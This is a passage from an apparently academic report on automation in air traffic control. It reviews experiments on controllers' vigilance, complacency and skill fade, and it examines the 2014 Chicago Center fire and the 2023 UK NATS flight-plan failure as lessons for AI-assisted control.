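|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 150 | 270 |
| 10 seconds per aircraft | 206 | 100 | 180 |
| 20 seconds per aircraft | 206 | 200 | 360 |
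| The tracks cross at right angles | 292 | 150 | 270 |
| The pair starts 100 miles apart | 356 | 150 | 270 |
| The instruction and the change of level take another 75 seconds | 206 | 225 | 345 |

At 10 seconds per aircraft, she can handle even the fuller sector. Once the table includes the time it takes to speak and the time an aircraft takes to climb or descend 1,000 feet, she is too late even with 10 aircraft. The example therefore shows which quantities a provider would have to measure before raising a sector's capacity because of its automation, but it cannot show that 18 aircraft are too many.

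A controller would also act as soon as she saw the conflict, without waiting until she had checked every flight. Suppose she checks the 18 aircraft in random order and recognises the danger once she has looked at both members of the pair. This takes 190 seconds on average, which seems just fast enough. But she can check only 13 aircraft in 206 seconds, and the probability that both members of the pair are among them is

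$$\frac{13 \times 12}{18 \times 17} \approx 0.51$$

The controller would be too late almost half the time, even though the average response time looks safe. The National Research Council warned policy makers that a model based on median response times can have very different implications from one based on the longest. Modelers therefore have to justify which they use.

Controllers search selectively, looking first at aircraft on the same level and at places where routes cross. A conflict alert that still worked would direct them to the conflicting pair, and a colleague could take over half the aircraft. But a power failure could disable the alert along with everything else, and the provider may have cut the colleague's position when it introduced the software.

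### What controllers lose when they only watch

In an FAA study, *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) tested how monitoring traffic instead of actively controlling it affects controllers. US airlines were gaining more freedom to choose their own routes, and the FAA expected that this might turn controllers into monitors. The participants worked through four simulated half-hour scenarios, either controlling the traffic or monitoring it, with different amounts of traffic. When they were monitoring, they felt that they had less work, but they were also less aware of the situation, and their awareness worsened as the task load rose.

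More worryingly, the controllers did not notice the difference, and rated their awareness about the same whether they had been controlling or watching. If this holds in operations rooms, supervisors cannot rely on controllers to report that they have lost track of the traffic. It would also be a problem for SESAR's level 3, where controllers decide how much to hand over to automation, because they may misjudge their own readiness. In one result that went the other way, Willems and Truitt found that controllers scanned the screen in a less structured way when they were in active control, so an orderly scan does not prove that a controller understands the traffic.

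Researchers call this kind of loss being out of the loop. In 2001, the psychologists Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman also compared active control with passive monitoring and found that, in heavy traffic, controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they were only monitoring. Although one experiment measured awareness and the other detection, both indicate that it is dangerous to give controllers a passive role in a busy sector, which is what providers do when they automate to increase capacity.

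Memory is probably part of the explanation. The National Research Council cites basic research, simulations and accident analyses as evidence that people remember a change they made themselves better than one somebody else made. A controller who stopped an airliner's climb at 31,000 feet knows why it is there and that it still has to climb. If software stopped the climb, she has to read this off the screen. The council's panel concluded that displaying what automation is doing is necessary but not sufficient, and that people seem to need to make active choices. It also cited 1997 research by Isaac on flight strips, the slips that carry the details of each flight. When software updated the strips, controllers lost awareness that they needed when the radar failed.

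This poses a problem for designs in which the controller approves each proposal with a click, because she might do so without working out the situation for herself. The panel's advice to have controllers speak or enter the instruction themselves is a reasonable precaution, but the panel did not report a test of whether it works.

### Aids that are nearly always right

Monitoring automation is only part of the problem, because most tools leave the controller with other work to do. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. They simulated free flight, a plan under which pilots would choose their own routes and take on some responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, the tool was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental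 workload with it than without it.

In the second experiment, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better when working manually than when using it. A provider that adopts such a tool for the benefits found in the first experiment also accepts some risk of the poorer detection found in the second. The results do not show that controllers are better off without the tool, which depends on how often it is wrong and how many conflicts they would miss on their own. A single conflict is also a narrow basis for estimating how much worse people become at catching errors.

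This effect is usually called complacency, meaning that people trust automation too much and so monitor it too little. The National Research Council describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected failures of highly reliable automation less well than when they performed the same task manually. The effect was stronger when they had several tasks at once than when they had only one. This suggests that "complacency" may be an unfair word. Someone with four jobs who pays least attention to the one that almost never goes wrong is dividing her attention sensibly, though she will still miss the failure when it comes. More reliable automation makes this worse, much as Bainbridge predicted, because people look less for failures that rarely happen.

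The panel cited two studies in which people in active control detected failures better than people who were out of the loop. It noted a third study, by Liu and colleagues, as an exception.

Controllers can also trust a tool too little, often because of false alarms. The panel gives the example of a warning system that detects 99.9% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 5.9% of harmless ones. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, then in 100,000 situations the system will correctly warn of about 100 dangers and raise nearly 5,900 false alarms. Only about one alarm in sixty is real, and controllers may learn to ignore them all. Pilots showed a similar tendency early on with TCAS and with the system that warns them of approaching ground. The same calculation applies to an AI system that predicts conflicts, because it does not depend on how the warning system works. Reducing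 false alarms would generally mean missing more dangers unless the predictions improved.

Automation also helped controllers in Brian Hilburn's experiments, as reported by the National Research Council. Experienced controllers handled simulated traffic in a sector near Amsterdam, either manually, with a tool for managing descending aircraft that detected conflicts, or with the same tool also advising how to resolve them. Hilburn measured their workload with a questionnaire and from their eye movements and heart rate. Workload rose with traffic, but both levels of assistance reduced it compared with manual control.

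Hilburn then had the advice switch on and off as the traffic rose and fell. Controllers had a lower workload than with constant manual control or constant advice, particularly in heavy traffic. They also responded better to occasional faults in the data link to aircraft, though the panel describes this only as a trend. These results support IFATCA's expectation that automation helps when controllers are busy. They also count against any general claim that giving software part of the decision leaves a controller less able to cope, because a tool that frees her attention at the busiest moment restores spare capacity.

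### Experiments from 2025

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied these questions again with much larger samples. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025), 192 people performed a simulated air traffic control task. Some had software that highlighted conflicts and near misses but left them to resolve the conflicts, some had software that resolved conflicts for them, and some had both. In each case the automation failed only once.

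A simple aid that keeps working can help people notice when a more advanced one fails. When only the conflict resolver failed, people who had both kinds of software noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolver, and the share who missed the failure was 8 percentage points lower. In 23.6 seconds, the two aircraft in the illustration would come more than 6 miles closer together, which is more than the separation minimum.

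But when both kinds of software failed together, the share of people who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than in the baseline group. When people had only the highlighting and it failed, the share was 42 points higher than baseline. Bowden and colleagues infer that participants had relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they assumed an aircraft pair without a highlight was safe.

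The tool whose failure most people missed in this experiment only presented information. This casts doubt on the idea that automation is harmless as long as people make the decisions. The National Research Council recommended concentrating on tools that gather and present information, and IFATCA would like AI to do much the same. People who had to resolve every conflict themselves may have missed the failure because they were busy with the highlighted conflicts, while the baseline group had little to do except watch for errors. Real controllers have plenty of other work, which could make them more like the group resolving conflicts.

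In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants also had either more or less automated help with conflicts, and had to step in when it missed one. Those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because a group can respond quickly to the problems it sees even if many of its members fail to notice them. For a provider, how often controllers fail to notice a conflict matters more than how fast they respond, since a slow controller may still act in time.

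Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants at intervals about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to learn whether their answers could predict how well they would take over. If so, a control centre might reduce automation or bring in a colleague before a failure. The centre would still need to check such reports against performance, given what Willems and Truitt found about controllers' ratings of their own awareness.

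The 2025 experiments support Metzger and Parasuraman's finding that people can come to depend on an aid and then respond worse when it fails. They contradict the simpler rule that less automation always means a safer failure. An earlier paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had already described the results on degrees of automation as somewhat mixed. Neither Western Australian experiment is a direct replication, because the participants were not working controllers and the tasks were different.

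### From conventional automation to AI

None of these experiments tested controllers on a machine-learning system that had gone wrong. Their results about attention probably apply to such systems, because people adjust their monitoring to how often a tool fails and how much else they have to do, whatever method the tool uses. The results about detecting failures apply less well. Conventional software may stop or leave out a warning. A machine-learning model may do that too, but it can also produce a plausible but wrong answer to a situation that was missing from its training data, and a controller would have only her own understanding of the traffic with which to recognize the error. If so, experiments with a missing highlight could underestimate how hard it is to detect a machine-learning system's failures.

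Developers of AI assistants know about these risks, but some have so far responded more with design rules than with measurements. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, an AI assistant developed with SESAR funding. CODA takes on routine supporting tasks when the controller is busy. Depending on its mode, it only informs her, recommends an action for her to confirm, or starts the action and lets her veto it. Only the controller separates aircraft and resolves conflicts, a rule meant to keep her in practice and in charge. CODA chooses its mode based on the traffic, the current and predicted workload, and estimates of how ready the controller is to act.

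Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules in workshops with expert controllers. They describe the benefits as expected from the design, not as demonstrated gains in the system's capacity, and they treat human-AI teaming as a goal that CODA has yet to reach. Workshops can establish what controllers would accept, but not whether they would notice a bad suggestion after three quiet hours. The results of Willems and Truitt give reason not to rely on controllers' own assessment of this. Restricting CODA to routine tasks limits the damage from a missed error, but it also means that success with CODA would reveal little about software that separates aircraft.

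Some researchers want to detect the loss of attention directly. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes an air traffic control simulator that runs at a high level of automation while the controller is vigilant and hands some tasks back to her if her vigilance falls. At this lower level of automation only, it also tracks her eyes and highlights any aircraft she has not looked at in the time it takes to fly 1.5 nautical miles (12 seconds at 450 knots). This could correct a lapse she is unaware of. But the highlighting is also an attention aid, and Bowden and colleagues found what can happen when people depend on such an aid and it fails. The system also needs to return work to a tired controller before the traffic is too heavy for her.

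### What a simulator can measure

A controller may wait years for a major failure in a real control room but only minutes in an experiment, where she probably suspects that something will go wrong because that is why researchers run such experiments. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 simulation study, participants spent eight minutes with high automation, eight with tools similar to today's, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. The simulated sector was busy, with more than fifteen aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. Short, busy sessions like these are useful for studying how people behave when automation changes under pressure, but they poorly reproduce the boredom of a quiet shift or the trust that builds up over years.

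Participants in a simulator know that a rare event could happen, which most likely makes them faster and more alert, so simulators will tend to underestimate the problem. The National Research Council recognised this in 1998, when it asked for research on how to estimate response times in operations from those in simulators. But simulators can also exaggerate the problem. Participants may not know the sector as well as controllers know theirs, and experiments on one person at a time leave out the mutual attention that Procter and Rouncefield observed, in which a colleague at the next desk can point out what a controller has missed.

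Small samples are a further difficulty. A failure fully surprises each participant only once, so each supplies one good observation. If 8 of 16 controllers miss the failure, the true share among all controllers could plausibly lie anywhere between about a quarter and three-quarters, which is too wide a range for setting a sector's capacity. Researchers can narrow it by repeating the failure, but then participants expect it. They can also recruit far more people, as Bowden and colleagues did, but few providers could spare 192 controllers. Small studies of experts and large studies of other people partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and it is encouraging that both find worse performance when people rely on an aid that then fails. However, they cannot provide a reliable number of seconds to replace the 15 in the illustration.

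A provider that already simulates new tools could come closer by including a single unannounced failure in an ordinary training session, and repeating this with different controllers over several years. It would have to record the slowest controller's response time as well as the average.

### Skills that fade

The experiments above concern how a controller can lose her picture of the traffic within one session. If she has enough time, she can rebuild it and then control as well as before. Extra time helps much less if she has lost the skill itself and no longer knows, for example, how to fit thirty flights around a storm. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* lists both losses under the same heading, out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, but they need different remedies.

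The evidence for skill loss is broad but indirect. Psychologists have almost always found that people forget skills they do not use, and the National Research Council had no doubt that fully automating a task would eventually cause this loss. But it wrote that the size of the decline in air traffic control was "not well-known". The automation of the time mostly handled data, and forgetting how to enter data by hand endangered no one. The panel worried more about tools that advise on conflicts, because a controller who relied on them might lose her own skill at resolving conflicts. It called for urgent research.

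Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. If software predicts flight paths, controllers may become worse at projecting them in their heads but better at resolving conflicts, because they have better information. The panel thought the net effect could be positive. But when the prediction is unavailable, controllers must project flight paths themselves before they can resolve conflicts, with a skill that may have weakened.

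Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and one experiment the panel describes gives it some support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people perform several tasks in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines. Midway through the session, participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected engine malfunctions about 66% better than before, and the benefit lasted for about 20 minutes. The panel expected that such practice would also preserve manual skills. That is plausible, but the experiment measured attention during a single session. It does not show how often a controller must separate aircraft herself to remain good at it after two years of supervising.

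Existing rules on practice may not help much. UK controllers must work a minimum number of hours on a sector each month, but this keeps them in practice only if they spend that time controlling. Once software makes most of the decisions, a controller could meet the minimum every month and hardly ever instruct an aircraft to turn. Regulators would then have to count something else, such as conflicts resolved without help, or require regular simulator sessions. Simulator training is also limited because, as the National Research Council pointed out, instructors have to prepare people for an open-ended set of circumstances, many of which may never occur.

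For this reason the panel recommended both recurrent practice in the manual skills that recovery requires and designs that make recovery independent of skills likely to fade. For example, a designer could give the conflict alert its own power supply, or have the failing system leave every aircraft on a clearance that keeps it separated for the next ten minutes. NATS already teaches recruits to prefer instructions that remain safe if no further instruction is given, and software could follow the same rule. The controller would then have 600 seconds instead of 206 to understand 18 aircraft. At 15 seconds each, she would finish with more than five minutes left, though she would still need enough skill to decide what to do next.

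## Chicago 2014 and the United Kingdom 2023: handling traffic after systems failed

Experiments can measure how one controller copes with a failure for a few minutes, but when a real system fails, whole organisations have to cope, sometimes for weeks. In September 2014 a fire shut down the en-route control centre for the Chicago area, and in August 2023 a single flight plan stopped the software that prepares flight data for controllers in the United Kingdom. Neither event involved AI, as telecommunications equipment failed in Chicago and conventional software failed in the UK. People separated the aircraft before and after both failures, so the events cannot show how controllers would manage if software that separated aircraft failed. They do show what air traffic control falls back on, how long the fallback takes to arrange, and how a backup can fail along with the system it was supposed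 to replace, all of which matter for AI as well.

### The fire at Chicago Center

On 26 September 2014 a contract employee deliberately set fire to the telecommunications equipment at Chicago Center in Aurora, Illinois. His last scheduled shift there had been eight days earlier, but he still had access to the equipment room. Chicago Center is one of 21 en-route centres in the United States, which control high-altitude traffic and distribute flight plans to other facilities. The fullest official account of the fire is *FAA's Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015), an audit that the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General conducted at the request of six members of Congress.

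The equipment carried the centre's voice and data links. Without it, the centre's main traffic computer was useless, and staff lost their phones and internet. The network ran along two independent fibre-optic routes outside the building, so that one could fail without interrupting service. But the primary and backup equipment inside stood close together with no barrier between them. The sprinklers contained the fire, but their water destroyed about half of the equipment racks. An earlier system had used halon gas instead of water, but the centre removed it after a nationwide ban on environmental grounds.

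The damage also disrupted facilities well beyond the centre. Chicago's approach control facility received its long-range radar picture through the centre, so it had to manage some aircraft beyond the effective range of its own radar. At Midway, the city's second airport, the tower's ground radar lost the labels that show each aircraft's flight number, speed and type. Several local officials told the auditors that they had not realised how many of their critical systems depended on the centre.

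### How neighbouring centres took over

Chicago Center's contingency plan had been written the month before and met all the FAA's requirements. It was designed for short outages with very little traffic, and it had no procedure for handing the airspace to anyone else. The FAA had stopped requiring one in 2009, reasoning that no outage had lasted more than a few hours and none had taken out communications, automation, radar and flight data all at once. This was a reasonable summary of past failures, but it didn't account for the possibility of a worse one.

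The FAA had chosen to rely on a spare centre in Atlantic City instead. It had declared the centre ready for activation in 2009, but Chicago had since moved to a newer computer system and Atlantic City had not. The FAA estimated that getting the spare centre into service would take at least four weeks, longer than the seventeen days Chicago Center took to return to normal.

In the first hours, supporting facilities rerouted high-altitude flights and increased the spacing between aircraft, while the main Chicago airports held flights on the ground. Chicago's staff then discarded the contingency plan and wrote a new one with the four neighbouring centres in Cleveland, Indianapolis, Kansas City and Minneapolis. They started from a 2008 contingency map that divided Chicago's airspace among these neighbours, but had to change it extensively because Cleveland's and Minneapolis's radar and radios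 could not reach parts of the airspace.

Moving the traffic required technical changes as well as a redrawn map. The neighbouring centres ran the same type of computer system, but it did not automatically let one centre control another's airspace, so each had to modify its own software. Engineers redirected radar data and added lines between facilities that did not normally hand aircraft to each other. In some cases local telephone companies took days to reroute a connection.

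The neighbouring controllers also did not know Chicago's airspace or procedures, so about 180 Chicago controllers travelled to the other centres to help cover gaps in radio and radar coverage and to enter flight data by hand. They brought knowledge to places where the equipment could not supply it, which is one part of adaptive capacity. That knowledge is so specific that even fully qualified controllers at neighbouring centres could not simply take over.

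### Handwritten strips and borrowed phone lines

Before the FAA installed a secure wireless network, Chicago's staff used their own mobile phones to send airspace maps to other facilities. The scheduling software could not assign controllers to another centre, so supervisors planned the shifts on a wall. The approach facility ran out of voice circuits, so it had twelve ordinary phone lines put in, but these occasionally dropped calls. The tower at Champaign, a smaller city south of Chicago, stayed open longer and handled up to four times its normal traffic.

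Flight plans were the biggest obstacle. Facilities that coordinated traffic with Chicago Center had to process them manually throughout the outage. At Midway, a controller radioed each departing pilot for the aircraft's details, altitude and route, wrote them on a paper strip, and typed them into the computer. The controller then telephoned the approach facility. Pilots waited 20 to 30 minutes to depart. The auditors concluded that this manual work added unnecessary risk because people make more errors when they copy data by hand. Improvising kept traffic moving, but it took some of the controllers' attention and left them less margin.

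In its reply to the audit, the FAA stated that within three days O'Hare, the main airport, was handling more than 80% of its average traffic and Midway more than 90%. The airspace returned to normal operations on 13 October. By then, workers had installed more than 20 equipment racks and 10 miles of cable and restored 835 circuits. Most of the airports' traffic had therefore come back while the centre was still out of action. However, the FAA was defending its record, the audit has no daily figures, and the FAA's figures leave out flights that cross Chicago's airspace without landing there. Officials at the centre found the return to normal harder, in many respects, than the first response. Airlines and other users reportedly lost more than $350 million.

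### What the Inspector General found wanting

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General made seven recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The auditors asked the FAA to apply the lessons of Chicago to every centre's plan, consider separating primary and backup equipment in future investments, and run more realistic exercises. Chicago Center had met its annual training requirement, but mostly with table-top exercises and fire drills for support staff, so its controllers had hardly practised. FAA officials pointed out that nobody can safely switch off a live system for training, but facility staff thought much more realistic simulations could avoid this problem.

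After the fire, the FAA set targets of restoring the 30 busiest airports to 90% of capacity within 24 hours and a centre's airspace to 90% within 96 hours. A year later, it had not completed the assessments that would show whether it could meet them. O'Hare's traffic took three days to recover to just over 80%, which suggests that the 24-hour target was ambitious, although traffic and capacity are different measures.

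A senior FAA official wanted each centre's plan to specify in detail how it would transfer airspace, flight paths and software settings, while Chicago's officials wanted flexible plans that they could adapt. The response to the fire gives some support to both views. Staff could decide within days which controllers should go where, but they could not quickly produce a radar feed or software configuration that nobody had prepared. Although the old, detailed map was wrong in many places, people who knew the airspace could correct it faster than they could have drawn a new one.

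### One flight plan stops two systems

28 August 2023 was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation. Airlines file a flight plan for each flight, and EUROCONTROL converts it to a standard format and sends it to the countries on the route. NATS then uses software called FPRSA-R to work out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and pass the details to controllers. At 08:32 the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An independent panel traced what happened next in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024):

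1. The airline's plan included a navigation point at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, with the code DVL. EUROCONTROL's system added more points along the route, including Deauville in northern France, whose code is also DVL.
2. NATS's software found the point at which the flight would enter UK airspace, and then looked for the point at which it would leave.
3. The first two candidates were not in the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them.
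4. The next candidate was Deauville. The software searched the original plan for DVL and found it, but this was the DVL in North Dakota.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and shut itself off from the controllers' system, so that it would not send them corrupt data.
6. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way, and shut itself off too.

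All this took about 20 seconds. The UK's primary and backup systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, so one of them might have survived a fire like Chicago's. But they ran identical software on identical hardware, so both had the same programming error. Chicago's designers had also protected their system against one kind of failure and left it exposed to another, because the backup equipment was in the same location as the primary.

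NATS had foreseen duplicate codes, and its design document required the software to handle them, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this requirement when programming it. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 version had contained another check, which would have detected that the result made no sense and sent this one plan to staff while the system processed the rest. The manufacturer had left the check out when it substantially rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known about the check, so it could not have asked the manufacturer to keep it.

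### What 15 million successful flight plans could prove

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft argued that testing could not reasonably have found such an unusual combination, and noted that the software had successfully processed more than 15 million plans. That record is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems.

If major failures occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability of having none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which is about 5% when $\lambda = 3/T$. The software had run for just under five years without a major failure, but even at a rate of 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months, it would have had a 5% chance of doing so. The 2021 version had run for less than three years, so the same calculation allows a rate of more than one failure a year. The true rate is unknown and may have been far lower, but a provider could not have concluded from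 the record alone that it could do without a fallback. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that has run for a few years without a major failure.

The software's response to the error is also open to criticism. NATS argued that shutting down was the safest option, because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and could not send the faulty plan to staff because it had not completed its checks. The panel thought that the design should have set the plan aside. The later discovery about the 2018 version supports the panel's view, since that version would have set aside the plan that caused the failure. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

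### Four hours of stored data

Controllers could still work normally at first, because their system always held flight data for the next four hours. This data was the main buffer, but its quality began to decline immediately because aircraft change speed, route and level, and airlines change their plans, especially to avoid delays. With automatic processing stopped, staff had to enter every change by hand.

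The software typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, and about 900 at its peak. Staff at NATS's centre in Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry and could process about 60 an hour. If 800 plans arrive in an hour and staff enter 60, the remaining 740 would take them more than twelve hours. They therefore gave priority to updating flights already in the air. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans. A few days of training might have added useful capacity, though far too little to keep up with normal traffic.

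NATS told the panel that it would have had to restrict traffic after about two hours however much data it had stored, because the changes would have become too numerous to enter by hand. More storage alone would therefore not have helped much. The flow management staff introduced limits in stages:

| Time | Limit on flights per hour | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | Stored data still available but becoming less accurate |
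| 12:30 | 60 | Stored data about to run out |
| 13:00 | 30 | Engineers have isolated the faulty plan but not yet restored the system |
| 15:24 | Staff begin to relax the limits | Automatic processing has been running again since 14:27 |
| 18:03 | None | Normal service |

According to NATS's own investigation, the first limit allowed about 75% of expected demand, and staff based it on how fast they could enter data. They could enter only 60 complete flight plans an hour, so they cannot have based the limit on entering a complete plan for every flight. Most flights were probably still in the store and needed only corrections. The 75% figure implies an expected demand of about 480 flights an hour, so the tightest limit allowed roughly 6% of it.

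The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights from places such as North America could still leave freely. Staff also let some priority flights depart without a slot.

### Why the repair took six hours

NATS's engineers first tried restarting the software, a sensible response to a failed component. But another system had kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue, because it removed a message only after receiving confirmation that it had been processed. Each time the engineers restored the connection, the queue delivered the same plan and the software shut down again. They had paused incoming messages but did not know that this one was outside the paused queue. Their first explanation was that a component had failed, which is consistent with the findings of the study of fundamental and situational surprise.

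The on-site engineers were generalists, and at 09:06 they called a specialist on standby. By 10:12 they had run out of remote options, and the specialist set off for Swanwick, arriving at 11:47. Full hardware restarts also failed. NATS contacted its own expert on the system at 11:53 and the manufacturer at 12:39. The manufacturer's engineers, who understood how the two systems exchanged messages, isolated the faulty plan within about 20 minutes.

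Michael O'Leary, Ryanair's chief executive, complained that key engineers had been "sitting at home" on a peak weekend (BNN Bloomberg, *UK ATC outage last year was worsened by poor communication, report finds*). The complaint is only partly fair, because the hardware restart that the specialist's presence allowed did not work. His absence did harm mainly because the team followed a fixed sequence and waited for him before calling in people who knew more.

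Calling the manufacturer sooner would probably have helped more, as NATS concluded. Restoring automatic processing took 108 minutes from the manufacturer's first call. If NATS had called at 10:12 and the repair had taken as long, processing would have resumed at noon, before the stored data ran out and the limit fell from 360 to 60. If it had called at 09:06, processing would have resumed just before the first limit took effect. These times are optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called, which helped the manufacturer find the right one.

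### Delays, costs and the independent review

Automatic processing was down for just under six hours, but some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were full. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and about 95,000 others had delays of more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. About 75% of the day's planned flights operated.

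The panel made 34 recommendations, 14 of which concern the treatment and rights of passengers. It asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements, so that it could keep as much capacity as possible for longer, and to match its engineering cover to demand. It also asked NATS to review how it checks software and where its primary and backup systems should use different programs. NATS already uses different programs for radar and radio communications, but considered them too expensive to develop and test for flight plans. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of another provider that did so.

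More staff could have provided a larger buffer. NATS calculated that about 200 additional people, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could manually match 80% of the software's capacity, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if these staff had prevented the entire loss, such a failure would have to happen at least once every seven to nine years to justify the expense. NATS also expected more data-entry errors. The panel accepted that hiring on this scale was not justified. It would also have been difficult to keep 200 people in practice for a job they might do for one day in five years.

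Warning airlines and airports early was a less expensive way to limit disruption, but NATS did it poorly. It held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure, and one group of regional airports learned of it from BBC news. NATS worried that warning people about every problem would cause needless disruption, since engineers fix many faults before they affect flights. Airlines and airports still preferred early warnings, even about faults that never affected flights, because they could prepare. The panel recommended earlier notice, regular updates and joint rehearsals of major incidents.

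The panel's most relevant recommendation for adaptive capacity was that the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, should give enough weight to lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit. The regulator had not audited the software's introduction in 2018 or its rewriting in 2021 because it considered them unlikely to create significant safety risks. The outcome supported that judgment, but the decision meant that nobody outside the project examined how much traffic the UK could handle without the software.

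### Who could intervene

| | Chicago, 2014 | United Kingdom, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the backup shared with the primary | The room | The software and type of hardware |
| Buffers that existed beforehand | Four neighbouring centres, an old airspace map | Four hours of data, seven manual terminals |
| Buffers that people made during the event | A new division of the airspace, 180 relocated controllers, extra phone lines | Exemptions for individual flights |
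| Who repaired the system | FAA technicians and contractors | NATS's engineers and the manufacturer |
| Time to restore it | 17 days | About 6 hours |

Controllers could do much more in Chicago than in the UK. They knew the airspace and could use radar, radios and desks at other centres. In the UK, controllers kept separating aircraft but could neither repair the software nor replace the missing data, so the outcome depended on the data-entry staff, the flow managers and a few engineers. The most important person to reach worked for another company. IFATCA's broad definition of a joint system, which includes designers, fits the UK failure well.

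Chicago's staff created more new buffers partly because they had to manage for over two weeks, while the UK's failure was over in an afternoon. If engineers had needed a week to repair FPRSA-R, NATS might have trained staff at Prestwick or borrowed people from elsewhere. This difference therefore does not prove that the UK's staff were less adaptable.

### How much human skill contributed to safety

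Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the UK failure. A week later, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA observations and comments relating to the NATS preliminary report* (2023) agreed with NATS that the failure had at no stage been a safety concern. The FAA maintained that the Chicago fire had not compromised safety. But serious incidents are rare even on normal days, so their absence does not show how much safety margin was left.

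Cutting traffic was essential. UK staff could enter fewer than a tenth of the usual flight plans, so however skilled they were, they could not have kept normal traffic moving safely for long. Even with less traffic, someone still had to separate the aircraft already in the air. Deciding when and how far to cut also took judgement. NATS's staff considered restricting individual areas, but decided they could not keep track of so many separate limits and set one for the whole country instead.

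We cannot quantify each contribution, but cutting traffic did most to preserve safety, and the staff's skill did most to restore traffic. In Chicago, staff could have preserved safety for seventeen days by allowing almost no flights. Their improvisation mattered because it restored most of the airports' flights within three days, at some added risk. The two events therefore support the claim that people's adaptive capacity is valuable in a surprise, but they are weaker evidence that safety depends on it when staff can cut traffic in time.

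This makes it important that staff feel free to cut traffic. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for 2023, a small fraction of the costs to others, and the panel wanted stronger financial incentives. NATS objected that large liabilities could discourage it from imposing restrictions that keep flights safe. The panel disagreed, arguing that safety already had priority in NATS's culture, its licence and the law. NATS's concern still matters because the people who lowered the limit from 360 to 60 had little time to decide. A regulator could reduce the conflict by penalising poor preparation instead of the restrictions.

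### Whether a more automated system would have the same fallback

Some of Chicago's problems came from too little automation, or from automation that was too inflexible. FAA officials called the inability to transfer flight plans automatically their biggest obstacle. The agency was planning a voice system that would let controllers talk to pilots anywhere in the country, and was considering a more flexible way to distribute radar data. If these had existed, the neighbouring centres could have taken over much faster. SESAR plans controller qualifications that are not tied to particular sectors. If controllers at the neighbouring centres had held such qualifications, 180 colleagues might not have needed to travel there.

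But Chicago's neighbouring centres could help only because the fire had not affected them. If every centre used the same software and received the same faulty flight plan, all of them could stop at once. As more centres rely on a common system, it becomes easier to move traffic between them after a fire, but a single programming error may also disrupt more of them.

A second copy of an AI model would have the same weakness as NATS's backup. Training a different model might help, but if both learned from the same traffic records, the same rare situations would be missing from their training data. An AI system might also fail less visibly. FPRSA-R produced a route that was obviously impossible, and a built-in check stopped it. If a model had produced a wrong but plausible route, a similar check might have missed it, and the controllers would have had to notice the error themselves.

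Staffing would matter too. Chicago had 180 controllers to send because people were separating aircraft by hand before the fire, and a centre that had halved its staff after automating that work would have fewer.

The greatest difference would be the time available. FPRSA-R prepared data hours ahead, so staff could wait almost two and a half hours before limiting traffic. If software that separated aircraft failed, controllers might have only minutes to recover. Flow managers would act sooner than in 2023, but they could not help at once. In 2023, the first limit took effect 17 minutes after NATS contacted EUROCONTROL. In that time, about 13 more aircraft would enter the invented sector from earlier, which automation had allowed to handle 45 an hour, and flights already in the air would keep coming after that. A provider therefore could not rely on cutting traffic to make up for the lost software.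 Its controllers would have to be able to handle the higher traffic without the software until the last of those flights had passed.

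## Project Bluebird: software that makes control decisions

No provider yet lets software separate aircraft, so nobody knows how often it would fail or how well it would cope with an emergency. The closest thing to evidence comes from Project Bluebird, a British research programme that has built software agents to control simulated traffic. In 2025 the project gave two of them an exam based on the one NATS sets its trainee controllers, and neither passed.

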